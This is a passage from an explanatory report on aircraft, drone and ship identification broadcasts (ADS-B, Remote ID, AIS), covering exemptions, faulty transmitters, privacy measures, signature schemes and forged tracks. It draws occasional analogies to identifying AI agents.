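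ADS-B In on the airliner would have given the crew much more time. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB estimated that a collision avoidance system with ADS-B In could have produced a first alert 59 seconds before the collision. Such a system might not have needed the helicopter's ADS-B Out, because ground stations rebroadcast the radar positions of aircraft that have only a Mode C or Mode S transponder to aircraft with ADS-B In.

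Better collision avoidance software would also have helped. In the NTSB's simulations, ACAS Xa, the version of ACAS X for airplanes, alerted the airline crew eight seconds earlier than TCAS had. When the simulated system could also give instructions at lower altitudes, the risk of a collision fell by more than 90%.

The helicopter crew had a form of ADS-B In. They carried tablets with an app that could show nearby traffic, and at least one was connected to a portable receiver during the flight. The airliner was broadcasting normally, so the app could have warned the crew 48 seconds before the collision. But Army pilots did not usually watch their tablets while flying low on these routes. They would not have heard the alerts either, because their helmets could not play them and the helicopter was too loud for the crew to hear the tablet directly.

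### A broken transmitter and a broad exemption

The helicopter was not broadcasting ADS-B Out. Its crew had permission to fly without it, and its equipment could not have broadcast anyway. Investigators found the transponder switched on, but its ADS-B broadcast function was off and its time source was set incorrectly. According to Homendy, at least one of these settings had probably been wrong since the Army installed the transponder in April 2023.

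A required check after installation should have revealed the fault, and the Army had no procedure for checking again later. Inspectors found wrong time settings on several other helicopters in the same battalion. Because many types of military aircraft use this transponder, the NTSB warned that the other armed services might have the same problem.

The transponder also sometimes sent a false identity. Since at least October 2023, a badly soldered connection had made it switch between the helicopter's own address and a wrong one. The error played no part in the collision because no other aircraft in the area was using that wrong address. Two nearby aircraft with the same address could confuse the systems that track them, even if nobody meant to deceive.

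The exemption may have helped to hide the broken transmitter. If the FAA receives no ADS-B messages from an Army helicopter, either the crew is using the exemption or the equipment has failed. The FAA had approved types of mission, not individual flights, so it had no list of permitted silent flights to check against. Similarly, if some AI agents were allowed to withhold their IDs, a service dealing with them could not tell an exempt agent from one whose deployer had made a mistake.

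The fault also makes it harder to tell how often the Army used the exemption. FAA records contain no ADS-B data from this helicopter for the two years before the collision, but that may be due to the wrong settings rather than constant use of the exemption.

The Army's own rules are better evidence that the helicopter's brigade had made the exemption routine, whatever the FAA expected in 2019. In 2024, the brigade told crews on sensitive missions to use Mode A or Mode C instead of ADS-B Out. Its definition of sensitive missions included flights to get to know the local area and training flights that went to mission sites or followed mission routes. NTSB investigators found that the pilot's annual test also met this definition.

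The Army may have included training because an observer who recorded training flights for a year could learn the routes and landing sites that crews would use in an emergency. In 2018, Europe's aviation regulator also proposed an exception for sensitive "operations or training".

On the night of the collision, however, the public could track the helicopter from Cabin John, Maryland, onward because its transponder was answering in Mode S. Receivers in several places can locate such an aircraft by comparing when its signal reaches each of them, and public databases showed the helicopter's track in this way. The Army had therefore given up the accuracy of ADS-B for that part of the flight without keeping the helicopter's position secret.

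Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, questioned the military's use of the exemption in March 2025. In *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (December 2026), her announcement for the committee, she accused the armed forces of exploiting it to fly near Washington and other busy airports without transmitting. The announcement gives no count of these flights. Cantwell was a lead sponsor of the bill to narrow the exemption.

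The FAA could not easily have tightened the exemption alone. The Pentagon had signed a separate agreement with the agency in 2018, and Congress wrote the military's exemption from transmitting ADS-B into the fiscal 2019 defense law, as Roll Call's *Army findings inject urgency into air safety bill talks* (2026) explains. Under a further agreement in May 2024, the Transportation Department could not require ADS-B equipment on special mission aircraft, and the Pentagon could keep a list of aircraft types that would go without ADS-B Out, either for security or because they would soon be retired.

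### Two bills and a compromise

The Senate unanimously passed the ROTOR Act in December 2025. The bill would have repealed the military's separate exemption and required ADS-B In. The Pentagon then withdrew its support, citing security and cost, and the bill failed in the House in February 2026. The House voted 264 to 133 in favor, one vote short of the two-thirds majority needed under the fast procedure its leaders had used. In April, the House passed its own bill, the ALERT Act, by 396 to 10. It gave the FAA more discretion over ADS-B and the military more room to fly without broadcasting.

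The security and cost arguments are best considered separately because they concern different equipment. Security is a reason to limit ADS-B Out, which broadcasts the aircraft's position to anyone with a receiver, but a poor reason to go without ADS-B In, which only receives signals.

Cost is mainly a problem for ADS-B In. Most military aircraft already have transponders that can broadcast ADS-B Out, but few helicopters would be ready for a built-in traffic display with alerts in the crew's helmets, and the Army alone has 3,585 helicopters. Portable receivers cost less, but the crew over the Potomac seems to have had one and received no usable warning.

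Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, who led the Army's own investigation, recommended a limited requirement for ADS-B Out, covering the area around Washington and the airspace of the busiest airports. For flights over heavily built-up areas, he recommended ordinary commercial receivers that feed ADS-B In data to the helicopter's own systems. The investigation, which became public in October 2026, does not represent the Pentagon's official position, but it shows that a senior Army officer who had studied the collision thought broadcasting was worth the loss of secrecy in crowded airspace.

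Senator Ted Cruz, the committee's Republican chair, responded that ADS-B In and Out would have saved all 67 lives. The NTSB's findings only partly support this. ADS-B In would have given both crews far more warning if the alerts had reached them, but they would still have had to find the other aircraft in the dark and avoid it. ADS-B Out on the helicopter would have changed nothing without ADS-B In on the airliner.

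By 18 November, negotiators from the two chambers had agreed on ADS-B In but were still discussing the military provisions, as Walsh reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* (2026). On 7 December they announced a full agreement, which keeps the ROTOR Act's name.

| | Senate's ROTOR Act | House's ALERT Act | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military use of ADS-B Out | Repeals the military's separate exemption and lets the FAA excuse only sensitive government missions | Adds exemptions for military aircraft on grounds of operational security | Narrows the exemption so that routine flights, proficiency flights and flights carrying other federal officials no longer qualify |
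| ADS-B In | Requires aircraft to carry it | Leaves the standards to the FAA | Requires it by the end of 2031 wherever ADS-B Out is compulsory |
| Outcome | Passed the Senate unanimously, failed in the House | Passed the House | No final vote by 7 December 2026 |

Under the compromise, a flight like the Black Hawk's could no longer go without broadcasting ADS-B, because it was a test of a pilot's proficiency. Flights carrying officials would also lose an exemption that the FAA offered in 2019, when it listed VIP transport as an example of a sensitive mission. The Pentagon keeps an exception for special mission aircraft, according to Walsh's *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (2026). The bill's effect will depend partly on which aircraft the Pentagon puts in that category.

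The ADS-B In requirement covers military aircraft too. Larger aircraft will need built-in systems with visible and audible alerts, while some others may use portable devices, as Daleo reported in *Congress Strikes Deal on ADS-B Legislation* (2026). The NTSB (2026) had gone further, recommending that the FAA require a cockpit display with audible alerts in every aircraft that must have ADS-B Out. A portable device could meet that standard if it played its alerts through the pilots' headsets, which the Army's tablets could not do.

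The compromise was not yet law on 7 December 2026. Congressional leaders planned to include it in a larger year-end package, which both chambers would have to pass and the president sign. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends, supporters will have to start again in 2027.

The bill also adds checks on the exemption. The FAA would have one year to revise its rules and agreements, and would then review the exceptions every year. Agencies that use an exception would face yearly compliance reviews, and the Transportation Department's inspector general would audit how well the FAA oversees them. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal spending and programs for Congress, would compare how much agencies used the exemption before and after the change. That comparison could be difficult if the FAA kept no better records after 2019 than before.

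Audits of who may fly without transmitting would not necessarily reveal a transmitter that has failed, so the NTSB asked the Army, and the Pentagon on behalf of all the armed services, to check at least once a year that each transponder has the right settings, is transmitting ADS-B and is sending the correct address. At the time of the request, the Army had ordered a one-time inspection but had no procedure for repeating it. In October, the Army said it was acting on its own investigators' recommendations, including an inspection of the ADS-B settings on all its helicopters. When negotiators announced their deal, 47 of the NTSB's 50 recommendations were still open.

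## Private aircraft and drones: changeable identifiers and limits on reuse of the data

Unlike the armed forces, private aircraft owners cannot turn off their identification signals, so anyone with a receiver can record where their aircraft fly. Most drones in the United States must also broadcast, under a separate system called Remote ID. The FAA and Congress have tried to protect owners and operators with changeable identifiers, filters on public tracking data, and limits on how recipients may use the data.

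### Temporary addresses for aircraft

Every ADS-B message contains a 24-bit number called the aircraft's ICAO address, after the United Nations agency for civil aviation. This number is normally permanent. *ADS-B Authentication* (Moskowitz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) notes that the number makes it easy to find out when and where a particular aircraft has flown. An observer needs only one message to search tracking websites for the aircraft's earlier flights.

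Under its Privacy ICAO Address program, the FAA gives an aircraft a temporary address that the public registry does not link to the owner. The FAA knows which aircraft has which address, so the address is a pseudonym and the government holds the link to the aircraft in escrow. Moskowitz and colleagues propose a similar scheme with a new address for every flight, whereas an aircraft in the FAA's program can keep the same address for many flights.

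The longer an aircraft keeps the same address, the more time an observer has to work out who owns it. Suppose a company keeps its only jet at a small airport. If an unknown address repeatedly leaves that airport for cities where the company has offices, the owner is easy to guess. A photograph of the jet's tail number, taken as it lands, would confirm the guess and identify every other flight under that address. Changing the address for each flight would stop the photograph from identifying the others, but the jet would still leave from the same airport, which could help an observer guess the owner.

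The FAA rejected masked identities for government aircraft in 2019 for the same reason. A private jet would be harder to recognise at a busy airport with many similar jets. An AI agent with a changeable ID could still be recognised if it used the same few services at the same time every morning.

### Filters on public tracking data

Owners can also ask the FAA to keep their flights off public maps through the Limiting Aircraft Data Displayed (LADD) program. The FAA then either removes the aircraft from the data feed it supplies to tracking companies or leaves it in and requires the companies, as a condition of receiving the feed, not to show the aircraft to the public.

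LADD covers only data from the FAA's feed. Websites such as ADS-B Exchange rely on hobbyists' receivers instead, so they can show aircraft that LADD hides elsewhere. The program therefore protects an owner from casual users of the largest tracking sites, but not from someone determined to follow the aircraft.

### Landing fees and the limits on purpose

A law can restrict how people use a signal even if they received it on their own equipment. In 2026, Congress argued over such a law because airports were using ADS-B data to identify aircraft that had landed and bill their owners. The House's ALERT Act included language from an earlier proposal, the Pilot and Aircraft Privacy Act, to stop this. According to Ryan's *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (2026), Section 105 would restrict public bodies and private companies from using ADS-B data to raise revenue from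 aircraft owners and operators without their consent. Airports could still charge landing fees but would have to identify the aircraft another way.

Supporters of the limit argue that billing discourages pilots from using safety equipment. In AVweb's *House Passes ALERT Act* (2026), a representative of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association says the limit ensures pilots have no such disincentive. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford told senators in May that ADS-B was meant for safety and awareness of nearby traffic, and that the agency had advised airports against using it to collect revenue.

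Airports replied that pilots already owe the fees. Todd Hauptli, head of the American Association of Airport Executives, told a Senate hearing in June that ADS-B helps airports collect money for safety projects, as Ryan reported in *Airports Object To ADS-B Landing Fee Limits In Safety Bill* (2026). Hauptli also said that some pilots had threatened to turn off ADS-B to avoid paying, which he argued would be bad for safety.

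Both sides can cite those threats. Airports can blame the pilots who make them, since turning off working equipment to avoid a bill breaks FAA rules. But the threats also suggest that billing could make the signal less reliable. Owners who stay out of busy airspace aren't legally required to install ADS-B Out, and a bill for every landing gives them a reason not to. Nobody in the debate has given a figure for how many pilots have switched off the equipment or gone without it because of fees.

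The consumer group Consumer Action for a Strong Economy called Section 105 "a tax break for the jet-set". In a poll of 1,000 likely voters that the group commissioned, 36% supported the provision and 25% opposed it when they first heard it described. After hearing arguments from both sides, 28% supported it and 49% opposed it. The group had an interest in the result. The large shift also suggests that many respondents had no settled opinion. The provision would not lower any tax or fee, but some owners would probably escape charges if airports could no longer identify them. The Congressional Budget Office expected the lost revenue to be small.

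Section 105 would also generally prevent officials from opening a civil investigation based only on ADS-B data. This limit is harder to defend than the billing limit because it restricts attribution, one of the main reasons to require an identification signal. If ADS-B showed a plane flying dangerously low over a town, an official might need a witness or other evidence before opening a civil investigation.

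The Senate's bill had no comparable limit, and the question was still under negotiation in late October, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). Walsh's account of the 7 December compromise does not make clear whether negotiators kept Section 105. Congress could vote on the compromise within days, possibly as part of a government funding bill, according to ABC News's *Congress ready to vote on aviation safety reforms* (2026). Montana, Florida and Louisiana already restrict ADS-B billing for at least some private aircraft.

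Limits on how data may be used work best against people who reveal what they are doing. An airport that breaks a billing ban has to send the owner a bill, which the owner can take to court, but a burglar can check whether a family's plane has left town without telling anyone. Congress can stop airports from using the data for billing, but owners who fear stalkers or thieves still need to hide their identity or location.

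### What a drone broadcasts

The FAA kept most drones off ADS-B because their transmissions could overload its radio frequencies and drown out signals from crewed aircraft. The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft*, the rule that created Remote ID, instead requires a signal that people nearby can receive on ordinary phones. From takeoff to shutdown, a standard drone must broadcast an identifier, the time, its emergency status, its position, altitude and speed, and the position and altitude of its control station.

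The operator may identify the drone by its serial number or, for more privacy, by a session ID. A stranger who records a session ID cannot look up the serial number, but the FAA can match the two and help the police find the operator. If each flight uses a different session ID, observers also cannot link the flights by comparing identifiers.

A drone that uses a session ID still broadcasts where its operator is standing. Someone who flies from their back garden broadcasts the position of their home, and a neighbor could use it to find them without any help from the FAA. The control station's position helps police stop a dangerous flight, but it also helps anyone who wants to confront the operator.

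Owners of older drones can attach a broadcast module, which sends its own serial number and the takeoff position. The FAA's list of required information for these modules does not include a session ID as an alternative to the serial number, so these owners get less privacy.

A drone without Remote ID may usually fly only within the operator's sight and inside an FAA-recognised identification area, which a flying club or school can ask the agency to establish. The FAA publishes a list of these areas, so an officer who sees a drone that is not broadcasting Remote ID can check whether it is inside one. Nobody could make a similar check on the Army helicopter in the Washington collision, because its exemption depended on the type of mission.

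### Broadcast or network Remote ID

Wing, a drone delivery company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, objected to the FAA's requirement that every operator broadcast. In *Broadcast-Only Remote Identification of Drones May Have Unintended Consequences for American Consumers*, Wing argues that someone tracking a delivery drone can see which home receives a package and when, whereas tracking an airliner reveals little about its passengers.

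Wing wanted the FAA to allow network Remote ID as well, in which an operator reports the drone's identity and location over the internet and people nearby look them up on a phone or in a web browser. The service could show a passer-by which drone is overhead without showing its complete route or earlier flights. Police could see those too if they had the right credentials and needed the information.

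The FAA proposed a network requirement but removed it from the final rule. According to *Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP) Requirements and Terminology* (Card, Wiethuechter and colleagues, 2022), one of its main reasons for choosing broadcast was that some remote and rural areas have no reliable internet access. A phone can receive a drone's broadcast directly, even where neither device can get online.

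Wing has a good argument that an internet service can refuse a request, whereas anyone in range can receive a radio signal. But the protection depends on how the company runs the service. If anyone can look up the drones overhead as often as they like, someone could search every few seconds and reconstruct a route. The service would also hold a central record of many customers' deliveries, with the same risks as a deployer's list of agent IDs. Broadcasting creates no such record unless someone sets up enough receivers to collect the signals. Hobbyists have done this for ADS-B, but drones' Wi-Fi and Bluetooth signals have a shorter range, so covering a city would take many more receivers.

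### The constitutional challenge

Tyler Brennan, who owns the drone shop RaceDayQuads, argued in court that Remote ID amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant and so violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches. In *RaceDayQuads v. FAA* (2022), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected the challenge. It reasoned that people who fly drones in the open air generally have no reasonable expectation of keeping the drone's location, or their own, private during the flight.

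The court considered the rule as written and left room for later lawsuits over how the government applies it. A drone owner might have a better case if, for example, police used stored broadcasts to compile a long record of that person's movements.

### How DRIP checks a drone's identity

Basic Remote ID is easy to fake. Card and colleagues write that under the technical standard that most systems build on, a drone's ID "can be merely an unsubstantiated claim". Someone could broadcast the serial number of another person's drone during an illegal flight and send the police to the wrong address. The Internet's main standards body has therefore developed the Drone Remote Identification Protocol (DRIP), which adds digital signatures to the broadcast.

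DRIP ties each identifier to a pair of keys. The drone keeps the private key, and its software calculates part of the identifier from the public key. Because a different key would produce a different identifier, a forger cannot simply copy the identifier and sign messages with their own key. The rest of the identifier shows, among other things, which aviation authority and registry are responsible for the drone.

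The operator registers the drone before flying. The registry signs a statement linking the identifier to the public key. It publishes the information receivers need in the Domain Name System, the directory computers use to find websites, and keeps the operator's personal details in a private database.

In flight, the drone broadcasts its identifier and position, the registry's signed statement, and its own signatures on recent messages. An app on someone's phone can then make three checks:

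1. It recalculates the code from the public key and compares it with the identifier.
2. It checks the registry's signature, which shows that the drone is registered.
3. It checks the drone's own signatures on its recent messages.

The phone can do all this without an internet connection if it has already stored the registry's public key.

The phone's owner still does not learn who is flying the drone, but can report the identifier to the authorities. Authorised officials who have proved their identity can then look up the operator in the private database. Card and colleagues compare the arrangement to car number plates, and argue that number plates would have negligible value if only 90% of cars displayed them. That seems too pessimistic for ordinary parking offences, but drivers planning a robbery would probably not display plates.

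Signatures cannot guarantee that a drone's reported position is correct. Most of the information comes from the drone itself, so a dishonest operator could sign false coordinates with a genuine key. An observer would need radar, a camera or a clear view of the drone to detect this. The FAA also does not require drones to broadcast a signature, so a drone can comply with the rule without using DRIP.

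### A signature for ADS-B

Forging an ADS-B message takes only readily available equipment, and the message is too short to hold a signature. A standard message is 112 bits long, with 51 bits for its main content, while the smallest suitable signature takes 512 bits. In a draft from March 2026, Moskowitz and colleagues propose signing only occasionally and protecting the messages in between with a chain of temporary secret keys.

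The aircraft's transmitter creates the whole chain before it starts broadcasting. It divides the flight into N intervals of about five seconds and chooses a random key for the last one, K<sub>N</sub>. It then calculates each earlier key from the one after it, using a function F that is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse:

K<sub>i</sub> = F(K<sub>i+1</sub>)

The calculation ends with K<sub>0</sub>, which the aircraft signs with its private key and broadcasts. A 20-hour flight needs 14,400 intervals.

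The transmitter uses the keys in the opposite order, starting with K<sub>1</sub>. During each interval, it attaches to its messages a 28-bit code calculated from their contents and the current secret key. It reveals that key shortly afterwards. The receiver then applies F to the revealed key, repeatedly if necessary, to see whether this produces K<sub>0</sub> or another key it has already verified. If it does, the key belongs to the same sender, and the receiver can use it to check the codes on its stored messages.

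A forger who hears a revealed key is too late to use it, because receivers reject new messages that depend on an old key. The forger also cannot calculate the next key without reversing F. Receivers need accurate clocks and must wait several seconds to confirm a message, which they can mark as pending in the meantime.

The same draft would let an aircraft prove that it is genuine while using a pseudonym. An authority could issue a certificate for a new address for each flight, and only authorised organisations could link the address to the aircraft. Anyone else could check that the messages came from a certified aircraft without learning which one. Air traffic authorities could also sign the aircraft's key to show that the flight has permission, which would help a fighter pilot decide whether an aircraft near restricted airspace should be there. Moskowitz and colleagues have not settled how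 a pilot who legally takes off without a flight plan would get a new certificate.

The extra data would travel in a part of the radio signal that existing receivers ignore. In laboratory tests, two commercial receivers could still read the ordinary messages. Many modern transmitters might need only new software, but older equipment on small aircraft would probably need replacing. Receivers would therefore have to accept unsigned messages for years, and a forger could keep sending them during that time. None of the approved signature methods that resist attack by quantum computers fit into ADS-B messages. The proposal was a work in progress rather than a standard, and the March draft expired on 1 October 2026.

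## Ships: switched-off and falsified AIS

Large ships use the Automatic Identification System (AIS) to broadcast their identity, position and course so that others can keep clear. As with ADS-B, anyone with a receiver can read the messages, which carry no digital signature. A US government aircraft needs the FAA's authorisation to stop transmitting for security reasons, but the captain of a merchant ship may switch AIS off on their own judgment. In 2026, fighting around the Strait of Hormuz gave many law-abiding tanker captains a good reason to do so. During the fighting, public maps also showed a tanker that probably doesn't exist.

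### What AIS broadcasts

When installing AIS, a technician enters the details that rarely change, such as the ship's name, type and dimensions, along with two identifiers, the MMSI and the IMO number. The MMSI is the ship's radio identity. The IMO number is named after the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, and a ship keeps it for its whole working life, even if a new owner renames the ship. Sensors supply the position, speed and heading automatically. The crew type in the rest, including the destination, the expected arrival time, the draught (how deep the ship sits in the water) and whether the ship is at anchor.

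Under IMO's *Performance Standards for a Universal Shipborne Automatic Identification System (AIS)* (2024), a ship at anchor reports its position every three minutes, and a ship moving at up to 14 knots reports every 12 seconds. A fast or turning ship may report every two seconds. Ships send their names and other fixed details every six minutes.

The destination is the closest thing in AIS to a statement of intent, and it is often hard to interpret. IMO's *Revision of the Revised guidelines for the onboard operational use* (2026), a proposal from EU governments and shipping organisations, reports that in 2,115 arrivals at Rotterdam, only 37% of the ships used the port's standard code. The rest used more than 30 other labels for the same place. Nobody could be sure which time zone the crews meant when they entered an arrival time. Most crews presumably did not mean to mislead anyone. The proposal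 would have crews choose from a list, but they could still type freely if nothing on the list fitted, and the IMO would not approve the change until 2030. AI agents that described their plans in free text could cause the same confusion without any dishonesty.

### Who must broadcast and who may stop

The SOLAS convention, the main treaty on safety at sea, requires AIS on ships of at least 300 gross tonnage (a measure of internal volume) on international voyages, on cargo ships of at least 500 gross tonnage on domestic voyages, and on passenger ships of any size. Each country decides how far the requirement applies to its fishing vessels, according to the UK Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *MGN 610* (2020).

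SOLAS exempts warships and other government ships on non-commercial service from its AIS rules, though it encourages them to comply where they reasonably can. A navy therefore doesn't need permission to sail its ships without AIS.

Other ships must keep AIS on at all times, except where international rules protect navigational information. The IMO kept this wording in *Resolution MSC.583(111)* (2026), which is due to take effect in 2028. The resolution also lets ships use a newer radio system instead of AIS. An approved surveyor or testing facility must check each ship's equipment every year, including its programmed identity and radio signal. The US Army had no such routine for the ADS-B transponders on its helicopters.

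The IMO's operating guidelines allow a master to switch AIS off if he or she believes that broadcasting might endanger the ship's safety or security. The master should record the reason in the logbook and switch AIS on again once the danger has passed. In areas where ships must report to a shore authority, the master should also tell that authority, unless doing so would add to the danger. It would be hard to write a workable rule without this discretion, because a master who sees pirates approaching can't wait for permission. But other ships and tracking companies can't tell at the time why a ship has stopped broadcasting.

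### Fishing vessels that stop broadcasting

In *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (2022), Welch, Clavelle and colleagues estimated how often fishing crews switch AIS off. They searched 3.7 billion AIS messages from 2017 to 2019 for gaps. Many gaps have innocent causes, such as radio interference in crowded waters or a lack of satellites overhead. They therefore kept only gaps that lasted at least 12 hours, occurred more than 50 nautical miles from shore, and fell in areas where satellites usually received more than ten messages a day from each vessel. They also required frequent messages from the vessel during the 12 hours before the gap. In a test on gaps that a tracking company had classified, 86% of the gaps the method flagged were deliberate.

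The search found 55,368 suspected cases. More than 40% of the fishing vessels in these waters had at least one, and the gaps hid between 3 and 6% of the fleet's time at sea. The share was highest, between 11 and 21%, for tuna boats that use purse seines, which are large encircling nets.

Welch and colleagues had to infer the crews' motives from where they went silent. They trained a statistical model to distinguish places where vessels disabled AIS from places where they fished normally. The best predictor overall was the presence of refrigerated cargo ships, which wait at sea to collect other vessels' catch. These transfers are often legal, but they can hide the origin of an illegal catch. Disabling also peaked around 200 nautical miles from shore, where most countries' exclusive economic zones end. The crew of the *Oyang 77* switched off AIS nine times beside Argentina's zone before the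 coast guard caught the vessel and the authorities charged it with fishing illegally inside the zone.

Other patterns suggest lawful motives. Tuna boats were more likely to stop transmitting near areas with many pirate attacks. Trawlers did so mostly in waters rich in chlorophyll, which indicates plankton and therefore good fishing. They were probably hiding the spot from rivals, who could use AIS to find it. But the model can't show why a particular captain stopped transmitting, and good fishing grounds also attract illegal fishing.

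The case for an innocent motive is strongest near Alaska, where US trawlers often disabled AIS. These trawlers also report to the US authorities through a separate vessel monitoring system (VMS), which crews can't legally turn off and competitors can't receive. Disabling AIS could therefore hide their fishing grounds from rivals while the regulator continued to track them.

This arrangement preserves attribution and commercial secrecy, but it doesn't protect other ships. They receive no VMS data, so they lose a warning when a trawler switches off AIS. How well the arrangement works also depends on which government gets the data. Argentina probably can't see VMS reports from a foreign squid boat just outside its waters, because those go to the boat's own government.

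### Ships missing from public tracking

Far more vessels are missing from public tracking than Welch and colleagues' figures suggest. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared satellite radar images of coastal waters from 2017 to 2021 with AIS positions. It found that 72 to 76% of industrial fishing vessels, and 21 to 30% of transport and energy vessels, matched no public AIS track. AIS alone suggested that Europe and Asia had similar amounts of fishing, but the radar images showed that 70% of the fishing vessels detected worldwide were in Asia.

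The higher figure doesn't measure cheating, because many of the vessels had no legal duty to carry AIS. Others may have been broadcasting where satellites receive the signal poorly, or where governments restrict data from receivers on shore. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributed only 11 to 16% of the unseen fishing activity to deliberate disabling, and most of the rest to technical problems. A service that receives no ID from most AI agents should be similarly slow to assume that their principals are hiding something.

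More recent figures are similar. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues, 2025) found that 67% of the industrial fishing vessels detected in coastal marine protected areas from 2022 to 2024 were missing from public tracking. In the areas with the strictest official category, the figure was 80%. *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* (Seguin and Mouillot) found that the overall share was about the same outside protected areas. It also found untracked vessels in the protected waters of EU countries, although the EU requires AIS on fishing vessels longer than 15 meters. The 67% figure is lower than the one in the 2024 study, but this doesn't prove that tracking has improved, because the two studies looked at different waters.

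### Tankers that go silent under attack

The analytics firm Kpler estimated that about 80% of traffic through the Strait of Hormuz crossed without AIS during two weeks in August 2026, according to FleetLeaks' *Hormuz Oil Traffic Goes 'Dark' as US Flips Iran's Playbook* (2026). The tankers crossed at night with support from the US military and stayed close to Oman, as far as possible from Iran's drones.

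One of them was the *Kiku*, a Greek-owned supertanker that had loaded crude oil in Qatar. According to FleetLeaks' *Middle Eastern Oil Producers Outmaneuver Iran* (2026), it switched off AIS near Dubai on the afternoon of 31 July. An Iranian drone had hit the ship a month earlier but failed to explode, so the captain had good reason to keep the ship's name, course and speed from the public.

Switching off AIS makes a ship harder to identify, but radar and satellites can still detect it (Sharma, *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, 2026). Journalists followed much of the traffic without military equipment. Using shipping data and satellite images, Reuters counted at least 116 ships involved in secretive oil transfers near the Strait of Hormuz since early May (MarineLink, *The U.S. is Using Iranian Oil Smuggling Tactics*, 2026). Switching off AIS probably helps most against an attacker who lacks good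 sensors or has to pick one ship out of many. It is hard to say how much it helped there, because the tankers also had darkness, distance and US protection.

The practice has also made public tracking less informative. Smugglers of Iranian oil had long switched off AIS, so a tanker near Iran with no signal used to look suspicious. By August, it was also normal for tankers avoiding attacks rather than sanctions to have no signal. A public map could also understate how much trade was moving. gCaptain's *Ships Transit Hormuz in Secret as US and Iran Trade Strikes* (2026) reports that visible crossings had almost stopped in July, but a few ships were still passing unseen.

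Sharma's main question is whether a ship's operator can later prove that the ship switched off its AIS for security and not to hide something. A logbook entry is weak evidence because the crew write it themselves. A confidential message to an authority before the crossing would be stronger evidence, since the crew could not invent it afterwards.

### Warships and the collisions of 2017 and 2018

In the past, US warships often received AIS signals without transmitting their own. In June 2017, the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and seven sailors died. Two months later, the *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore, and ten died. Neither destroyer was broadcasting AIS. The NTSB mainly blamed crew mistakes and poor Navy oversight, but its report on the *John S. McCain* listed the Navy's AIS policy among the safety issues.

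Admiral John Richardson, then head of the Navy, told a Senate committee in September 2017 that the Navy had taken a distorted view of operational security and that its warships would now switch AIS on in busy waters. The Navy had revealed little by doing so near Singapore, where people on hundreds of passing ships could see a destroyer anyway.

The Norwegian frigate *Helge Ingstad* was also receiving AIS without transmitting it when it collided with the tanker *Sola TS* near Bergen on 8 November 2018. Everyone survived, but the frigate sank. According to Norway's accident investigators, the tanker's pilot saw a ship approaching and asked the local traffic center to identify it. The frigate had reported to the center earlier, but the operator had not kept track of it and could not answer at first. By the time the pilot had a name to call on the radio, there was too little time to avoid the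 collision.

The investigators also found that the frigate's crew mistook the tanker for a stationary object, even though the tanker was broadcasting AIS. They reported that the tanker's bright deck lights made its navigation lights hard to see, that the frigate's bridge team was inexperienced, and that the traffic center lacked adequate systems for monitoring ships.

Even so, the missing signal mattered more here than it did over the Potomac, where the airliner had no ADS-B In. The tanker and the traffic center both had working AIS receivers, so a broadcast from the frigate would have given them its name several minutes earlier. The pilot needed only a label that the frigate's crew would answer to. A navy that wants to hide which of its ships is present could therefore broadcast a pseudonym near merchant traffic, though the signal would still reveal the ship's position.

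### Ships and positions that do not exist

On 22 November 2026, signals on ship-tracking websites showed an Iranian supertanker called the *Khat Shekan* leaving the Persian Gulf with a full cargo, bound for China. By the next day it seemed to have passed the US naval blockade, which would have been the first such passage since the US reimposed it in July. Analysts quoted in gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026) thought the position was very likely fake and the ship might not exist. It had no IMO number or earlier voyages, and a search for its MMSI in the IMO's database found nothing.

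The ship's name means "Line Breaker", and some analysts suggested that Iran was showing how easily it could confuse anyone monitoring the strait. Iran's foreign ministry did not immediately respond to a request for comment. If the signal was propaganda, the forger may not have cared that experts would recognize it as fake within a day, because the story still reached the news.

A smuggler has more reason to make a forgery convincing. gCaptain also reports that before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil often broadcast false positions or took the identities of demolished ships. A demolished ship has a genuine IMO number and a long history of voyages, so the checks that exposed the *Khat Shekan* might not reveal the forgery until someone looked up whether the ship still existed.

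The requirement to broadcast makes these forgeries more useful. Nearly all large merchant ships must use AIS, so a tanker that goes silent in peacetime attracts attention. It can avoid that attention by appearing to wait at anchor in an ordinary port while it loads oil somewhere else. AIS helps honest crews, who want others to know where they are, but without a way to check who sent a message, the requirement also makes it easy for dishonest crews to look honest. Websites that admit visitors according to the name in their User-Agent string have the same problem.

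A forger can also send false signals in someone else's name. In 2021, Bjorn Bergman, an analyst at the environmental groups SkyTruth and Global Fishing Watch, identified fabricated tracks for nearly 100 warships from the United States, Russia and various European countries. Satellite images showed empty water at some of the reported positions. That June, AIS tracks showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. Bergman did not establish who had fabricated the tracks.

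These navies could not have prevented the forgeries by turning off their own AIS. Switching it off may have made the problem worse, since a warship that is not broadcasting has no genuine track to contradict the false one. A commander or government might mistake a faked approach by a warship for a real provocation.

A ship may also broadcast a false position without anyone on board knowing. AIS takes its position from satellite navigation, usually GPS, and a transmitter on land can drown out or imitate the satellites' weak signals. In *Above Us Only Stars* (2019), the research group C4ADS counted 1,311 civilian ships affected by suspected Russian interference since 2016. As with drones, a valid signature on the broadcast would not show that the position was right.

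### Checking AIS against satellite images

An independent sensor can reveal silent ships and false positions. Analysts use AIS data to calculate where each broadcasting ship should have been when a satellite image was taken, then try to match these positions to the ships in the image. An unmatched ship is either silent or out of range of the receivers, and an unmatched AIS position may be false.

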